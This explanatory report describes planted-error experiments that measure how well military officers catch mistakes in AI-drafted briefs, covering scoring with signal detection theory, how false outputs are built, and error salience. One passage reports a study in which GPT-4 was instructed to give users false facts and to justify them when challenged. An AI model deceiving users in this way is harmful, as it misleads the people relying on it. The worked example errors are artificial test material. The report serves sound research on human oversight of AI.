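# Planted errors in experiments on military AI decision support

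## What a planted-error experiment is and why it is needed

A planted-error experiment measures how well people check the output of a decision aid. A decision aid is any system that gives a person information or advice for a decision, such as a target classifier or a language model. The experimenter puts a false statement or recommendation, called a planted error, into the aid's output and gives the output to participants to use in a task. The experimenter then records who notices the error, who accepts it and who corrects it. Participants normally also see clean outputs, which the experimenter has checked and found to contain no error.

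The method matters to armed forces because some staffs already let AI draft their orders. In an account published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, members of a US Army brigade staff describe talking through a scheme of manoeuvre for twenty minutes while a transcription tool ran. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had written a first draft of the brigade operations order from the transcript.

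Suppose an officer on such a staff is reviewing an AI-drafted brief. One line places an enemy battalion north of a river, but the battalion is south of it. The officer notices nothing odd and plans a crossing based on that line. An observer who does not know where the battalion is cannot tell that the officer has made a mistake, because accepting a line in a brief is usually the right thing to do. If the officer had struck the line out, the same observer could not tell whether the officer had caught an error or distrusted the brief needlessly. To score the output and the officer's response, the observer needs ground truth, the known correct answer.

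### Why ordinary use seldom supplies ground truth

Most military plans are never tested in the situation they were written for. A staff writes several courses of action but the commander picks only one, and many contingency plans are never used. When a force does carry out a plan and it goes badly, the cause could be the brief, the weather, the enemy or the force's own execution.

Asking experts is the obvious substitute, but it works better for some questions than for others. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Four planners with joint military education credentials each judged the same 190 points in AI-written briefs as pass or fail, and they split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement (Fleiss' κ) was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected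 by chance and 1 is unanimity. They had a written pass/fail rule for every point, which an officer reading a draft does not have. Disagreement of this size is much less of a worry for a question with one right answer, such as a battalion's location, than for a judgment such as whether a brief has brought out the tension between two missions.

Real errors can also be scarce. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which companies' AI tools and human operators solved the same planning problems. In the third experiment, 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, against 48 percent of the humans', according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that the officer in charge reported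 no hallucinations. The comparison somewhat favours the machine, because the figure is for the best of six companies' tools, its developers had reformatted the whole briefing package for it, and the organisers had deliberately put the humans under pressure in unfamiliar problems. Still, at a 97 percent rate, a study of how well officers catch errors would need an officer to review more than 300 plans to see ten bad ones.

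Important errors can also surface late. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a false report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report alleged that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military had begun planning on the basis of it. From a case like this, a researcher can learn about one error and one outcome, but not how many readers doubted the report or how many other false reports nobody caught.

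### Three sources of ground truth

Because the experimenter writes the planted error, they know where it is and what the correct value should be, and they can show every participant the same error in the same sentence. They also control how many errors there are and how easily a competent reader could notice them. The drawback is that planted errors may be unrealistic, since a person's idea of a plausible machine error may differ from the errors a machine makes.

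Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, weigh that cost in designing a commercial test of how well people work with AI. In every format but one, they leave the AI unscripted, so candidates deal with whatever mistakes it happens to make. In the remaining format, candidates check an AI's draft, and software inserts errors after the model has replied, because the test doesn't work unless the draft is certain to contain errors.

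A second source is the aid's own errors, which are genuine but slow for experts to find. In *What's Going On With Me*, a study of patient letters written by the now long-outdated GPT-4, reviewers went through 860 sentences to find 31 that were medically wrong. Long military briefs written by current models contain more errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted three to five wrong moves in a typical brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Counting them required expert-written scoring rules with 1,257 items for ten scenarios.

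Experts also miss errors, especially ones like those in the second DASH experiment, which a general described to reporters as subtle (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons proposed without regard to the weather. If the experts overlook such an error, the output enters the experiment labeled as error-free, and a participant who correctly reports the error is marked down.

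The remaining source of errors is the aid's own mistakes on tasks with settled answers. An experimenter could give a language model a few hundred fuel calculations, or have a classifier identify aircraft from a recorded exercise, and keep the cases it gets wrong. The correct answers are then undisputed, and the experimenter doesn't have to invent any errors. But the experimenter cannot choose which items the aid gets wrong, and a good model may make almost no mistakes on simple tasks. When Peh and colleagues tried a current commercial model on their own test materials, it got a multi-step calculation right in five out of five runs and noticed two conflicting figures in ten out of ten. The failures will tend to come from harder questions, which the officer may well get wrong too. A low catch rate would then reflect the difficulty of the question more than any willingness to defer to the aid.

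*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Of these, 15 used a real AI system and 7 used a simulated one. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so their results may not apply to trained officers. A later section covers whether people treat planted errors as they would real ones.

### Four outcomes and the names for them

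Once ground truth is available, every response to an output falls into one of four cells.

| | The officer accepts it | The officer rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The output is right** | The plan rests on a true location | Under-reliance: the officer discards a true location |
| **The output is wrong** | Over-reliance: the plan rests on a false location | The officer keeps the false location out of the plan |

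Raees and Papangelis use over-reliance and under-reliance in this sense, and they excluded from their review any study that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI. An agreement rate combines all the cases in the left-hand column, so an officer who accepts everything from an aid that is right 97 percent of the time will score very well on it.

The cells describe single responses, whereas automation bias is a tendency to follow a decision aid instead of doing one's own checking, even when the aid is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an aid's advice even when it is right. A single response is not enough to establish either tendency. An officer with two minutes and no map may accept a false grid reference from an AI, but would have accepted the same reference from a sergeant. To attribute the acceptance to automation bias, an experimenter needs either a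 comparison, for instance with officers who received the same false reference from a human, or a record of what the officer checked.

Complacency is a lapse in monitoring, as when an officer stops checking the AI's locations on the map because the last forty were correct. A complacent officer and a careful one hand in the same plan as long as the outputs are correct, so an experiment can tell them apart only when an output contains an error.

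Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide the resulting mistakes into two types. In an error of commission, a person follows an incorrect direction from the system. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The officer who plans around the misplaced battalion commits an error of commission. If the brief had left out a minefield and the officer had therefore routed a company through it, that would be an error of omission.

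Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the requirements that AI-written briefs had failed to meet. They attributed 60 percent of the failures to leaving something out altogether and under 2 percent to incorrect or unsupported content, with 28 percent unclassified. An experiment that plants only false statements tests for errors of commission, so it misses omissions, the most common failure in briefs written by current models.

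Kahn and colleagues discuss two accidents that show how the cells apply outside the laboratory and where they fit badly. In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, which killed three people. In some of that year's Patriot friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that left the decision to a human, who accepted the wrong output and confirmed the engagement.

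In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Under extreme stress, they seem never to have taken in the system's answer, rather than considering it and rejecting it. The record doesn't show enough about their reasons to call this algorithm aversion, even though they acted against a correct output.

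### Telling errors from correct statements

To score a participant, the experimenter has to count both the planted errors the participant flags as wrong (hits) and the correct statements the participant flags as wrong (false alarms), because an officer who flags every line of a brief will catch every error in it. The hit rate, H, is the share of planted errors flagged, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of correct statements flagged.

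Psychologists developed signal detection theory for tasks such as picking a faint signal out of noise. The theory separates two reasons why these rates vary between people. One is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), which is how well a person tells wrong statements from correct ones. The other is the criterion, written c, which is how much evidence of error the person needs before flagging a statement. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI, and Peh and colleagues apply it to people who check AI drafts.

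In the theory, each statement seems wrong to the reader to some degree. These degrees form a bell curve for correct statements and another for wrong statements, which has the same width but is centred on a higher degree. The curves overlap, and the reader flags any statement that falls above a cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves, and the criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to their midpoint, both measured in standard deviations.

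To recover those distances from observed rates, the experimenter uses a function called z. It converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve: z(p) is the point with a share p of the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. If the midpoint between the two curves is zero, their centres lie at d′/2 and −d′/2, and the areas above the cut-off give z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first, and then adding them, yields the two standard formulas:

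d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Take two officers who each flag 80 percent of the planted errors. The first also flags 10 percent of the correct statements, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. The second flags 60 percent of the correct statements, for a d′ of 0.59 and a c of −0.55. On hits alone they tie. The second officer is in fact much worse at telling true from false, and catches errors mainly by doubting most of what is on the page. A d′ of zero means that the person flags correct and wrong statements at the same rate. (Both formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which happens often when a brief holds only a few errors; the section on scoring deals with that.)

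A low d′ can have more than one cause. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the relevant cues are available to the person overseeing a system and whether that person can pick them up. Even a skilled officer has no way to detect the error in the battalion's location without a second source for it.

The best cut-off, c, depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and Peh and colleagues give a rule for setting it. If one statement in twenty is wrong, and a missed error is as harmful as a needless query, an officer should flag a statement only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from an error as from a correct statement. If a missed error is 19 times as harmful as a needless query, the greater harm offsets the rarity of errors and the best c is zero.

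Readers comparing studies should check how each one defines a hit and a false alarm. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is following correct advice and a false alarm is following wrong advice. If every statement is either followed or flagged, these definitions give the same d′ as the ones used here but reverse the sign of c. A negative c in that paper therefore means that a person tends to accept statements, while in this report it means that a person tends to flag them.

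### Why not simply ask people whether they trust the aid

Evidence from military users suggests that trust questionnaires are a poor guide to behaviour. If they predicted it well, there would be little reason to run experiments with planted errors, which cost far more. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a study in which 17 active-duty US Army aviators handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes each. The aviators could switch on automation for any task, and it was roughly 70 percent reliable in half the trials and 90 percent in the rest. They answered a questionnaire on their general readiness to trust automation before the trials, and another on their trust in this system after each one.

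The two questionnaires agreed to some extent, but neither predicted how much of the time an aviator kept the automation on (all p > .48). Workload and the type of task were better predictors. Aviators more often accepted a prompt to use the automation when they were busier, and more often switched it on unprompted for tracking and resource management.

With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. It also recorded when aviators handed work to the automation, which doesn't show whether they caught its mistakes, since an aviator might leave the automation on throughout and still notice every fault. To measure that, Ranes and colleagues would have had to score the aviators' responses to particular faults.

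## Writing false outputs that can be scored

A planted error is useful only if the experimenter can show that the line is wrong and that the lines around it are right. Most published detail on how to do this comes from outside the military. In 2025 and 2026, several groups planted errors in scientific papers and clinical notes to test language models as reviewers. The models' catch rates can't be applied to officers, but an experimenter planting errors in a staff brief will face the same problems in constructing them.

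### From draft to matched pair

The experimenter starts with a scenario file containing the orders, reports, maps and tables that a staff would have. The AI system under study writes a brief from that file, because a person would struggle to imitate the system's layout and phrasing. The experimenter then freezes the text so every participant reads the same words.

The next step, checking every statement in the draft against the file, is slow. It is needed even when the draft starts from a document that professionals have already approved. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 reference notes by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one public collection and 7.1 in another. They therefore listed the facts from each transcript and corrected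 the note to match, but 17 of the 98 still failed the strictest final check. The military equivalent is a sheet that sets each checkable statement beside the line in the file that supports it. If a statement has no support, the experimenter deletes it or adds a supporting document.

The statement to falsify should affect a decision, and participants should be able to reach the evidence against it. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had a language model list a paper's central claims and then write an error that broke one of them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a filter for weak edits. It removes a changed number if nothing later in the paper uses it, because a reader would take the change for a typo. It also removes a changed parameter that is still within its allowed range, because that isn't an error. Even a valid error can be too obvious, so experimenters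 run pilot tests. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, had to rework his first set of errors because AI reviewers found them too easily.

The edit should be small, because rewritten text can fit poorly with the text around it. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters read 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers and judged that 34 percent did not flow with the neighbouring sentences, although only 8 percent sounded obviously AI-written. An officer might flag such a line because it reads badly, without knowing that it is false, and the experimenter would still count the error as caught.

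After making the change, the experimenter has to trace its consequences through the rest of the text. Fox and colleagues found that 32 percent of the facts in their repaired notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove a fact completely, 44 percent of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. They discarded those notes rather than trying to patch them.

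Sometimes an experimenter will want a planted error to contradict the rest of the document. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one planted error changes a 2.25-fold speed-up to a 2.5-fold one near the start of a paper but leaves the true figure in the results section, so a reader can catch it from the document alone. If the experimenter changes every mention, a reader can catch the error only by checking the source file. Both designs work as long as the answer key lists every passage that the change affects. Xi and colleagues had a model collect those passages and gave credit for flagging any of them. Without such a list, an officer who notices the conflict but marks the true figure as the suspect one would be scored as raising a false alarm, despite having found the error.

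Experts then have to confirm that the line is wrong. In a manual audit of 40 planted errors, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* counted 33 as valid, 2 as not errors and 5 as ambiguous. A flawless checker might score only 33 out of 40 on that set. Xi and colleagues did better, with human judges accepting 53 of 59 errors from one model and 57 of 59 from another. The rejected ones restated assumptions or limitations that were already in the papers. For a military brief, two experts with the file open should separately judge whether a competent officer could defend each line, and a line is unusable if either expert thinks so.

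Finally, the experimenter keeps a clean twin of the false output, identical except for the error and its consequences, and gives it to a comparable group of participants. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, kept an unaltered copy of each of 30 papers alongside three altered copies. *Trust or Verify?*, a trial of diagnostic advice, has a control group of doctors who see recommendations without planted errors. Suppose 60 percent of officers flag a false grid reference, and 25 percent of those given the twin flag the true one in the same sentence. Much of the apparent detection is then general suspicion of grid references. The twin also gives a baseline for decisions, since some officers would choose the bad option even with a correct brief.

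### Three worked errors

Each of the errors below would fit in the brief of a hypothetical brigade that has to cross a river at one of two sites, 4.5 kilometres apart. The times are rough estimates for an officer who already suspects the line is wrong and has the file open. A pilot study should replace them with measured times.

| Planted error | What exposes it | Time to check | Decision it spoils |
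|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy tank company is at grid 472 816 (true grid: 427 816) | A patrol report in the file | One to five minutes, depending on the number of reports | Which site to cross at |
| 40 vehicles, each burning 300 litres a day, will use 12,000 litres in two days (true total: 24,000) | Multiplication | Under 30 seconds | How many fuel tankers to send |
| Paragraph 6-112 of a current manual requires the commander to hold back a third of the force until the crossing is complete (chapter 6 ends at paragraph 6-98) | The manual | Two or three minutes with a searchable copy; impossible without one | How much of the force crosses first |

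In a six-figure grid reference, the first three digits give the distance east and the last three the distance north, in steps of 100 metres. Swapping two digits to turn 427 into 472 puts the company 4.5 kilometres too far east, opposite the eastern site instead of the western one. An officer who accepts the line will prefer the western site, where the company really is. If the clean draft also describes the company as overlooking the western site, the experimenter changes that to "eastern" and moves the symbol on the sketch map, but leaves the patrol report unchanged. The report has to be the latest on that company, and the brief has to give the time of the sighting. Otherwise an officer could reasonably suppose that the company had moved, and the experts could not call the line false.

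The false fuel total is the amount for one day, so it looks as if someone simply forgot to multiply by two. The staff would send two 6,000-litre tankers instead of four, and the vehicles would run dry after the first day. For a harder version, the experimenter can move the daily rate from the sentence to a logistics table, which might lengthen the check to a couple of minutes. The wording needs care, because the line would be true if the brief gave 12,000 litres as the amount to deliver and the vehicles set off with a day's fuel in their tanks. In the audit for *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, numerical errors were one of the two types in which the doubtful cases clustered, even though they look safe to write.

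For the doctrine error, the experimenter has to establish that the rule does not exist, so the experts have to search for the rule itself rather than only check the paragraph number. If the same rule appears elsewhere in the manual or in a related one, an officer who accepts the line has the right rule with the wrong reference, and the mistake does not harm the plan. Participants also need a copy of the manual within reach.

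Readers may not check a source even when they have access to it. On astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues found that the AI agent Claude Code, given detailed instructions, caught 91 percent of planted numerical errors but only 27 percent of citation errors. It had online access to research papers but never retrieved one. On machine-learning papers it caught 60 percent of the citation errors, possibly because it could judge many claims from memory. Officers who teach river crossings could similarly detect the invented paragraph from memory, so the experimenter should ask beforehand which manuals participants know well.

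It helps to log which documents each officer opens, because an officer who never opened the patrol report and one who opened it but misread the grid will both choose the wrong crossing. The log shows which of them didn't check. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and between attempted and successful checks. Nearly all the studies they review measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly.

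All three examples are false statements. To plant an omission, the experimenter deletes something true, such as a minefield on the approach to the western site, and checks that it doesn't also appear in another paragraph or on the map. The experts then have to agree that a competent brief would include it, since a short brief can reasonably leave out many facts. Omissions can be very hard to catch. In Litvak's test, 11 AI reviewer set-ups together caught 93 of 100 planted errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

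### Surprising statements that are true

If every odd-looking line in a brief is false, an officer can score perfectly by flagging whatever looks odd, without opening the file. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. An officer who flags by appearance will then also flag the surprising truths, which count as false alarms.

Each surprising truth should match a planted error in how unlikely it looks and how long it takes to check. The match for the false grid reference could be an enemy position that has shifted several kilometres since the previous day's brief, with a fresh report in the file to confirm it. For the fuel error, the brief might put the two-day consumption of 12 generators at 8,640 litres, which looks high but is correct at 15 litres an hour each. The match for the invented paragraph should be a real, accurately cited paragraph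 containing a rule that most officers would not expect.

To test the match, the experimenter can show both lines to officers who don't have the file and ask how plausible each one is. If the ratings are about equal, plausibility won't help participants tell the truths from the errors. An officer who relies on it will have a d′ near zero on those lines, while an officer who checks the file will keep the truths and reject the errors. Surprising truths need especially careful verification, because participants will challenge them more often than ordinary lines, so a mistake in one will distort the scores more.

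### Errors that nobody planted

Suppose a brief has 50 statements, five of which are planted errors. The experimenter believes the other 45 are correct, but three of them are the model's own mistakes, which the check missed. Two officers each catch four of the five planted errors and flag two correct statements. Officer A also catches all three of the model's own mistakes, and Officer B catches none of them.

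| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded hits | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Recorded false alarms | 5 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Recorded d′ | 2.06 | 2.54 |
| True hits | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| True false alarms | 2 of 42 | 2 of 42 |
| True d′ | 2.82 | 1.67 |

Officer A is much better at checking but gets the lower recorded score, because three unplanned errors in 50 statements are enough to reverse the ranking.

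Xi and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using only papers that had passed peer review. Litvak did not assess the faults already in his ten papers. His best system made 512 comments to catch 71 planted errors, and he could not tell how many of the other comments were right, so his benchmark has no false-alarm rate. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of language models and some mechanical checks to examine the flags that AI reviewers raised on unaltered papers. For every system except two small open-weight ones, under 9 percent of those flags on the astrophysics papers were clearly false, so treating every flag as a false alarm would have inflated the count more than tenfold.

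A second check after the experiment can catch some of the errors that the experimenter didn't plant. Experts review every supposedly correct statement that any participant flagged, without knowing who flagged it. If a statement is wrong, the experimenter drops it from the scoring for everyone or counts it as an extra error. The check misses errors that no participant flagged.

### Getting a model to state a falsehood

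An experimenter can plant an error by editing a finished text or by giving a live model hidden instructions to state the falsehood. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used hidden instructions in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. Their 77 participants worked with GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to give a wrong ranking of survival items, 11 altered facts from an article and 20 false details about a trip to Copenhagen. For the trip, they had the model produce accurate recommendations and then falsify them. They also instructed it to justify the errors if a participant questioned them. An officer in such a study could ask a follow-up question without immediately exposing the planted error.

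GPT-4 is long out of date, and the method may not work on current models. In October 2026, Peh and colleagues told a commercial model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, and it did not comply in any of five runs. Sometimes it explained why it was refusing, which revealed the attempt to plant an error. This is another reason they use software to insert errors afterwards. Five runs of one model are weak evidence about models in general, but models also occasionally refused when Xi and colleagues asked them to write scientific errors.

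A drawback of software insertion is that an officer in a live conversation can ask the aid to confirm the tank company's location, and the model may well read the patrol report and give the true grid. The experimenter can close the conversation once the draft appears, or leave it open and count such a question as a legitimate check.

A larger problem is that participants could use a second AI to find the planted errors. When Peh and colleagues gave their model a draft containing errors along with the source, it corrected every error in all 10 runs in one set and all 5 in another. An officer who pastes the brief and the file into a chatbot could probably catch the false grid and the false fuel total without reading either document. The invented paragraph would be harder to catch this way if the manual were not in the file.

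If officers can use a second AI, a study measures whether they think to use it and how well it performs, as well as their own ability to check the first AI's output. That is reasonable for testing whether a headquarters with its usual tools keeps errors out of its plans. To test how well officers read an AI's brief, the experimenter has to prevent them from using other AI tools. In either case, the experimenter needs to know who used one, because mixing aided and unaided officers makes the catch rate impossible to interpret.

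### The AI floor

Peh and colleagues give a way to work out how much a second AI weakens a test. They define an item's AI floor, c, as the chance of passing it with the best strategy that takes almost no effort and none of the skill under test, such as pasting everything into the AI and sending back the reply. Let F be the chance that a person can do the human part of the item. If everyone who can't do it falls back on the cheap strategy, the chance of passing is

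P = c + (1 − c)F

When c is 0.5, half of the people who lack the skill pass anyway, so a pass is weaker evidence of skill. Statisticians use the term "information" for the precision with which an item measures a person's ability, and the share of it that survives a floor is 1 − c/P. For a person whose ability matches the item's difficulty, F is one half and P is (1 + c)/2, which makes the surviving share (1 − c)/(1 + c). Information adds up across items, so the experimenter needs

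(1 + c)/(1 − c)

times as many items to get the original precision back. The factor is 1.22 for a floor of 0.10, 1.67 for 0.25 and 3 for 0.50. A study that needed 12 planted errors without a second AI would need 36 with a floor of one half. For weaker participants the loss is greater, because most of their passes come from the AI.

When given the source, the model made the correction in all 10 runs, which suggests a floor close to 1 for items that ask only for the errors to be fixed. Even if the floor were about 0.74, the lowest value that fits those runs at 95 percent confidence, an experiment would need nearly seven times as many items, which is impractical.

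An experimenter can estimate c, the probability that a low-effort strategy passes, by running the strategy many times before any officer takes part. Five runs without a pass show only that c is below 0.45 with 95% confidence, and it takes 29 to show that it is below 0.10. The runs should include the strongest low-effort strategy. Ten of Peh and colleagues' 16 test items held up against a candidate who copied the AI's answer, but only three of those ten held up in every condition when the researchers simulated better tactics, such as pasting the task in pieces or passing each new message to the AI. In one item, adding six facts that were irrelevant to the human task reduced how often the model made the mistake the item relied on, from 9 times in 10 to 4 in 10. The experimenter must therefore estimate c again after any change to the model or the file.

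The formula applies only if people either do the human part or hand over the whole item, so it doesn't cover an officer who checks the grid personally but leaves the fuel to a chatbot. An experimenter can also try to lower the floor by delivering the evidence late, such as by radioing in the patrol report after the officer has pasted the file into the chatbot. The chatbot then lacks the report unless the officer types it in as well.

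## How noticeable the error is

An experimenter can learn little from a planted error, even a provably false one, if every officer notices it or none could. The salience of an error is how easily a competent person notices it with the materials and time available. Salience can determine a study's main result before any officer takes part.

How noticeable a planted error is can change an experiment's conclusion, even when the officers and the tool are the same. Suppose two experimenters use the brigade whose 40 vehicles burn 24,000 litres of fuel in two days. One plants a total of 240,000 litres, ten times too large, and 19 of 20 officers catch it. The other plants 25,920 litres, 8 percent too large, and 3 of 20 catch it. The first experimenter reports that officers are vigilant, and the second reports that they trust AI blindly.

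### Size, visibility, effort and consequence

Calling one of these errors obvious and the other subtle conflates four properties that an experimenter can vary separately.

| Property | 240,000 litres | 25,920 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the deviation | Ten times the true total | 8 percent above the true total |
| Visibility on the page | Out of scale with the rest of the brief | Looks like any other figure |
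| Effort needed to check | One multiplication | One multiplication |
| Consequence if missed | The staff sends 40 tankers instead of 4 | The staff sends 5 tankers instead of 4 |

Checking the arithmetic takes the same effort whether the planted error is small or large, since anyone who does the multiplication gets 24,000 litres and sees that the brief is wrong. But an officer who knows roughly how much fuel a brigade burns can also reject 240,000 litres at a glance. The small error therefore measures how many officers check the arithmetic, while the large one mostly measures how many recognise an absurd figure. Either is worth knowing, as long as the experimenter says which one the study measured.

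The size of an error doesn't determine how much harm it does. If the planted total were 8 percent too low, at 22,080 litres, the staff would still send four 6,000-litre tankers, so missing the error would do no harm. Swapping two digits of a grid reference barely changes the page, but it can send the brigade across the river in front of a tank company. Small deviations may also be defensible. An officer may take the extra 1,920 litres for a reserve, so the brief has to state that the total includes none.

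Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, show how much the choice of error can affect a result. They gave 419 online participants answers from GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Some answers were accurate, and others contained a minor or a major fabrication. Participants who saw no warning about inaccuracies detected 25 percent of the minor fabrications and 48 percent of the major ones. However, the major ones were also more outlandish. In one example, the minor version changed white to pale violet, while the major version changed it to neon green and added a secret kept by space agencies. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of an error's size from the effect of how conspicuous it is.

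*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of visibility. Its 125 participants each checked ten worked solutions to school maths problems, many of which contained an injected error. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, to produce four layouts with the same reasoning. The detection rate was 73.5 percent with plain text and 85.6 percent with a diagram of the steps, and people using the diagram were also about seven seconds faster per problem. Some of that gain may reflect lower effort, because the diagram, unlike the plain text, came with a summary of the problem's numbers.

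Tone also affects how noticeable an error is. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each judge one explanation that GPT-4V, a now outdated model, had written about a moral scenario. Compared with neutral wording, confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 40 percent. A planted line should therefore sound as confident as the true line it replaces.

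Effort matters because people decide whether a check is worth making. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes verification easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the role of effort using mazes and a simulated AI that sometimes named the wrong exit. In an experiment with 340 people, explanations made no difference to over-reliance on the AI in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, where checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Two more experiments, with 340 and 286 people, found a larger reduction when the explanation was easier to check.

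On this account, a low catch rate for errors that take a lot of work to check may reflect a sensible use of time. An officer who spends three minutes on each of a brief's 50 lines needs two and a half hours to review it.

The stakes also affect whether people check. In another maze experiment, with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that over-reliance fell as the payment for a correct answer rose. In interviews and written answers, a quarter of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) described checking a model's output according to how serious a mistake would be. But people can respond only to the stakes they perceive. An officer who doesn't know that the brigade owns just four tankers has little reason to double-check a total that calls for five. It is worth asking a few officers how much harm a mistake in each line would do and comparing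 their answers with the actual harm.

### Evidence from failing autopilots

The oldest evidence comes from flight simulator studies, in which experimenters can set the exact size of a fault. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews these studies. In 1977, Gai and Curry had two pilots monitor automatic landings and introduced errors into the airspeed indicator or the glide-slope indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is on the correct descent path. The pilots detected larger errors faster, and glide-slope errors faster than airspeed errors. The study supports a link between error size and detection speed, but with only two pilots it gives little idea of how strong that link is.

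A 1968 study by Vreuls and colleagues has more trials. In some of them the autopilot simply stopped controlling the aircraft, and in others it drifted off course at a quarter of a degree per second. Pilots missed 39 of 216 dead autopilots (18 percent) but only 5 of 216 drifting ones (2 percent). Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect a dead autopilot and 7.2 seconds to detect a drifting one. A caution light reduced the misses, although it left the faults themselves unchanged. (A dead autopilot is closer to missing advice than to wrong advice, which may account for part of the difference.)

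Pilots vary widely in how quickly they react to a fault. Beringer and Harris (1997) tested 24 pilots, who reacted within five seconds when the autopilot rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees per second. When the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level, drifted slowly, they took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes. In Beringer's earlier study of 29 pilots, responses took 21 to 85 seconds for a slow pitch drift and 12 to 54 seconds for a roll 30 times as fast, so some pilots caught the slow fault sooner than others caught the fast one.

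How easily pilots notice a fault also depends on what they are doing at the time. Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots land a simulator with no outside visibility. The pilots took longer to detect faults in stronger wind, and they missed faults only on an axis they were flying by hand. Kessel and Wickens found the opposite in simpler tracking tasks, where people who were controlling the system noticed faults faster than people who were only watching it. Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling a system helps when it supplies cues about the fault and leaves enough attention to use them. Gawron finds this explanation plausible.

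These autopilots date from the 1960s to the 1990s. Their faults usually become easier to see with time, because a drifting aircraft gets further off course every second, whereas a false fuel total in a brief stays the same until the vehicles run out of fuel. The detection times therefore can't be used to estimate how long an officer needs to notice an error, though the finding that people catch larger errors more readily agrees with what Nahar and colleagues found for text.

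### Measuring salience before the study

McBride, Rogers and Fisk reviewed research on how people manage automation errors, a process they divide into detecting, understanding and correcting an error. They group the influences on this process into those of the automation, the person and the task, plus emergent variables that arise from combinations of these. If they are right, the experimenter can't tell from the text alone how noticeable an error is. An instructor may easily spot a false paragraph of doctrine that a logistics officer would miss. The experimenter therefore has to measure how noticeable the error is to people like those in the main study.

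Experimenters usually measure how noticeable an error is with a separate test group of officers similar in rank, training and experience to those in the main study. The test group gets the same brief and scenario file, and ample time. The experimenter tells them that the brief contains errors, but not how many or where. They write down what is wrong with each line they flag and what the correct value should be. A count of flags alone would miss mistakes like those in the study by Vreuls and colleagues, where aircraft pilots who noticed a fault sometimes blamed the wrong axis or switched off the wrong part of the autopilot.

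The share of readers who correctly identify an error is a usable measure of how noticeable it is. The time they take and the documents they open help to explain why the error is easy or hard to notice. Some readers should instead get an otherwise identical version without the error, because people who are looking for errors flag more of everything, including correct material.

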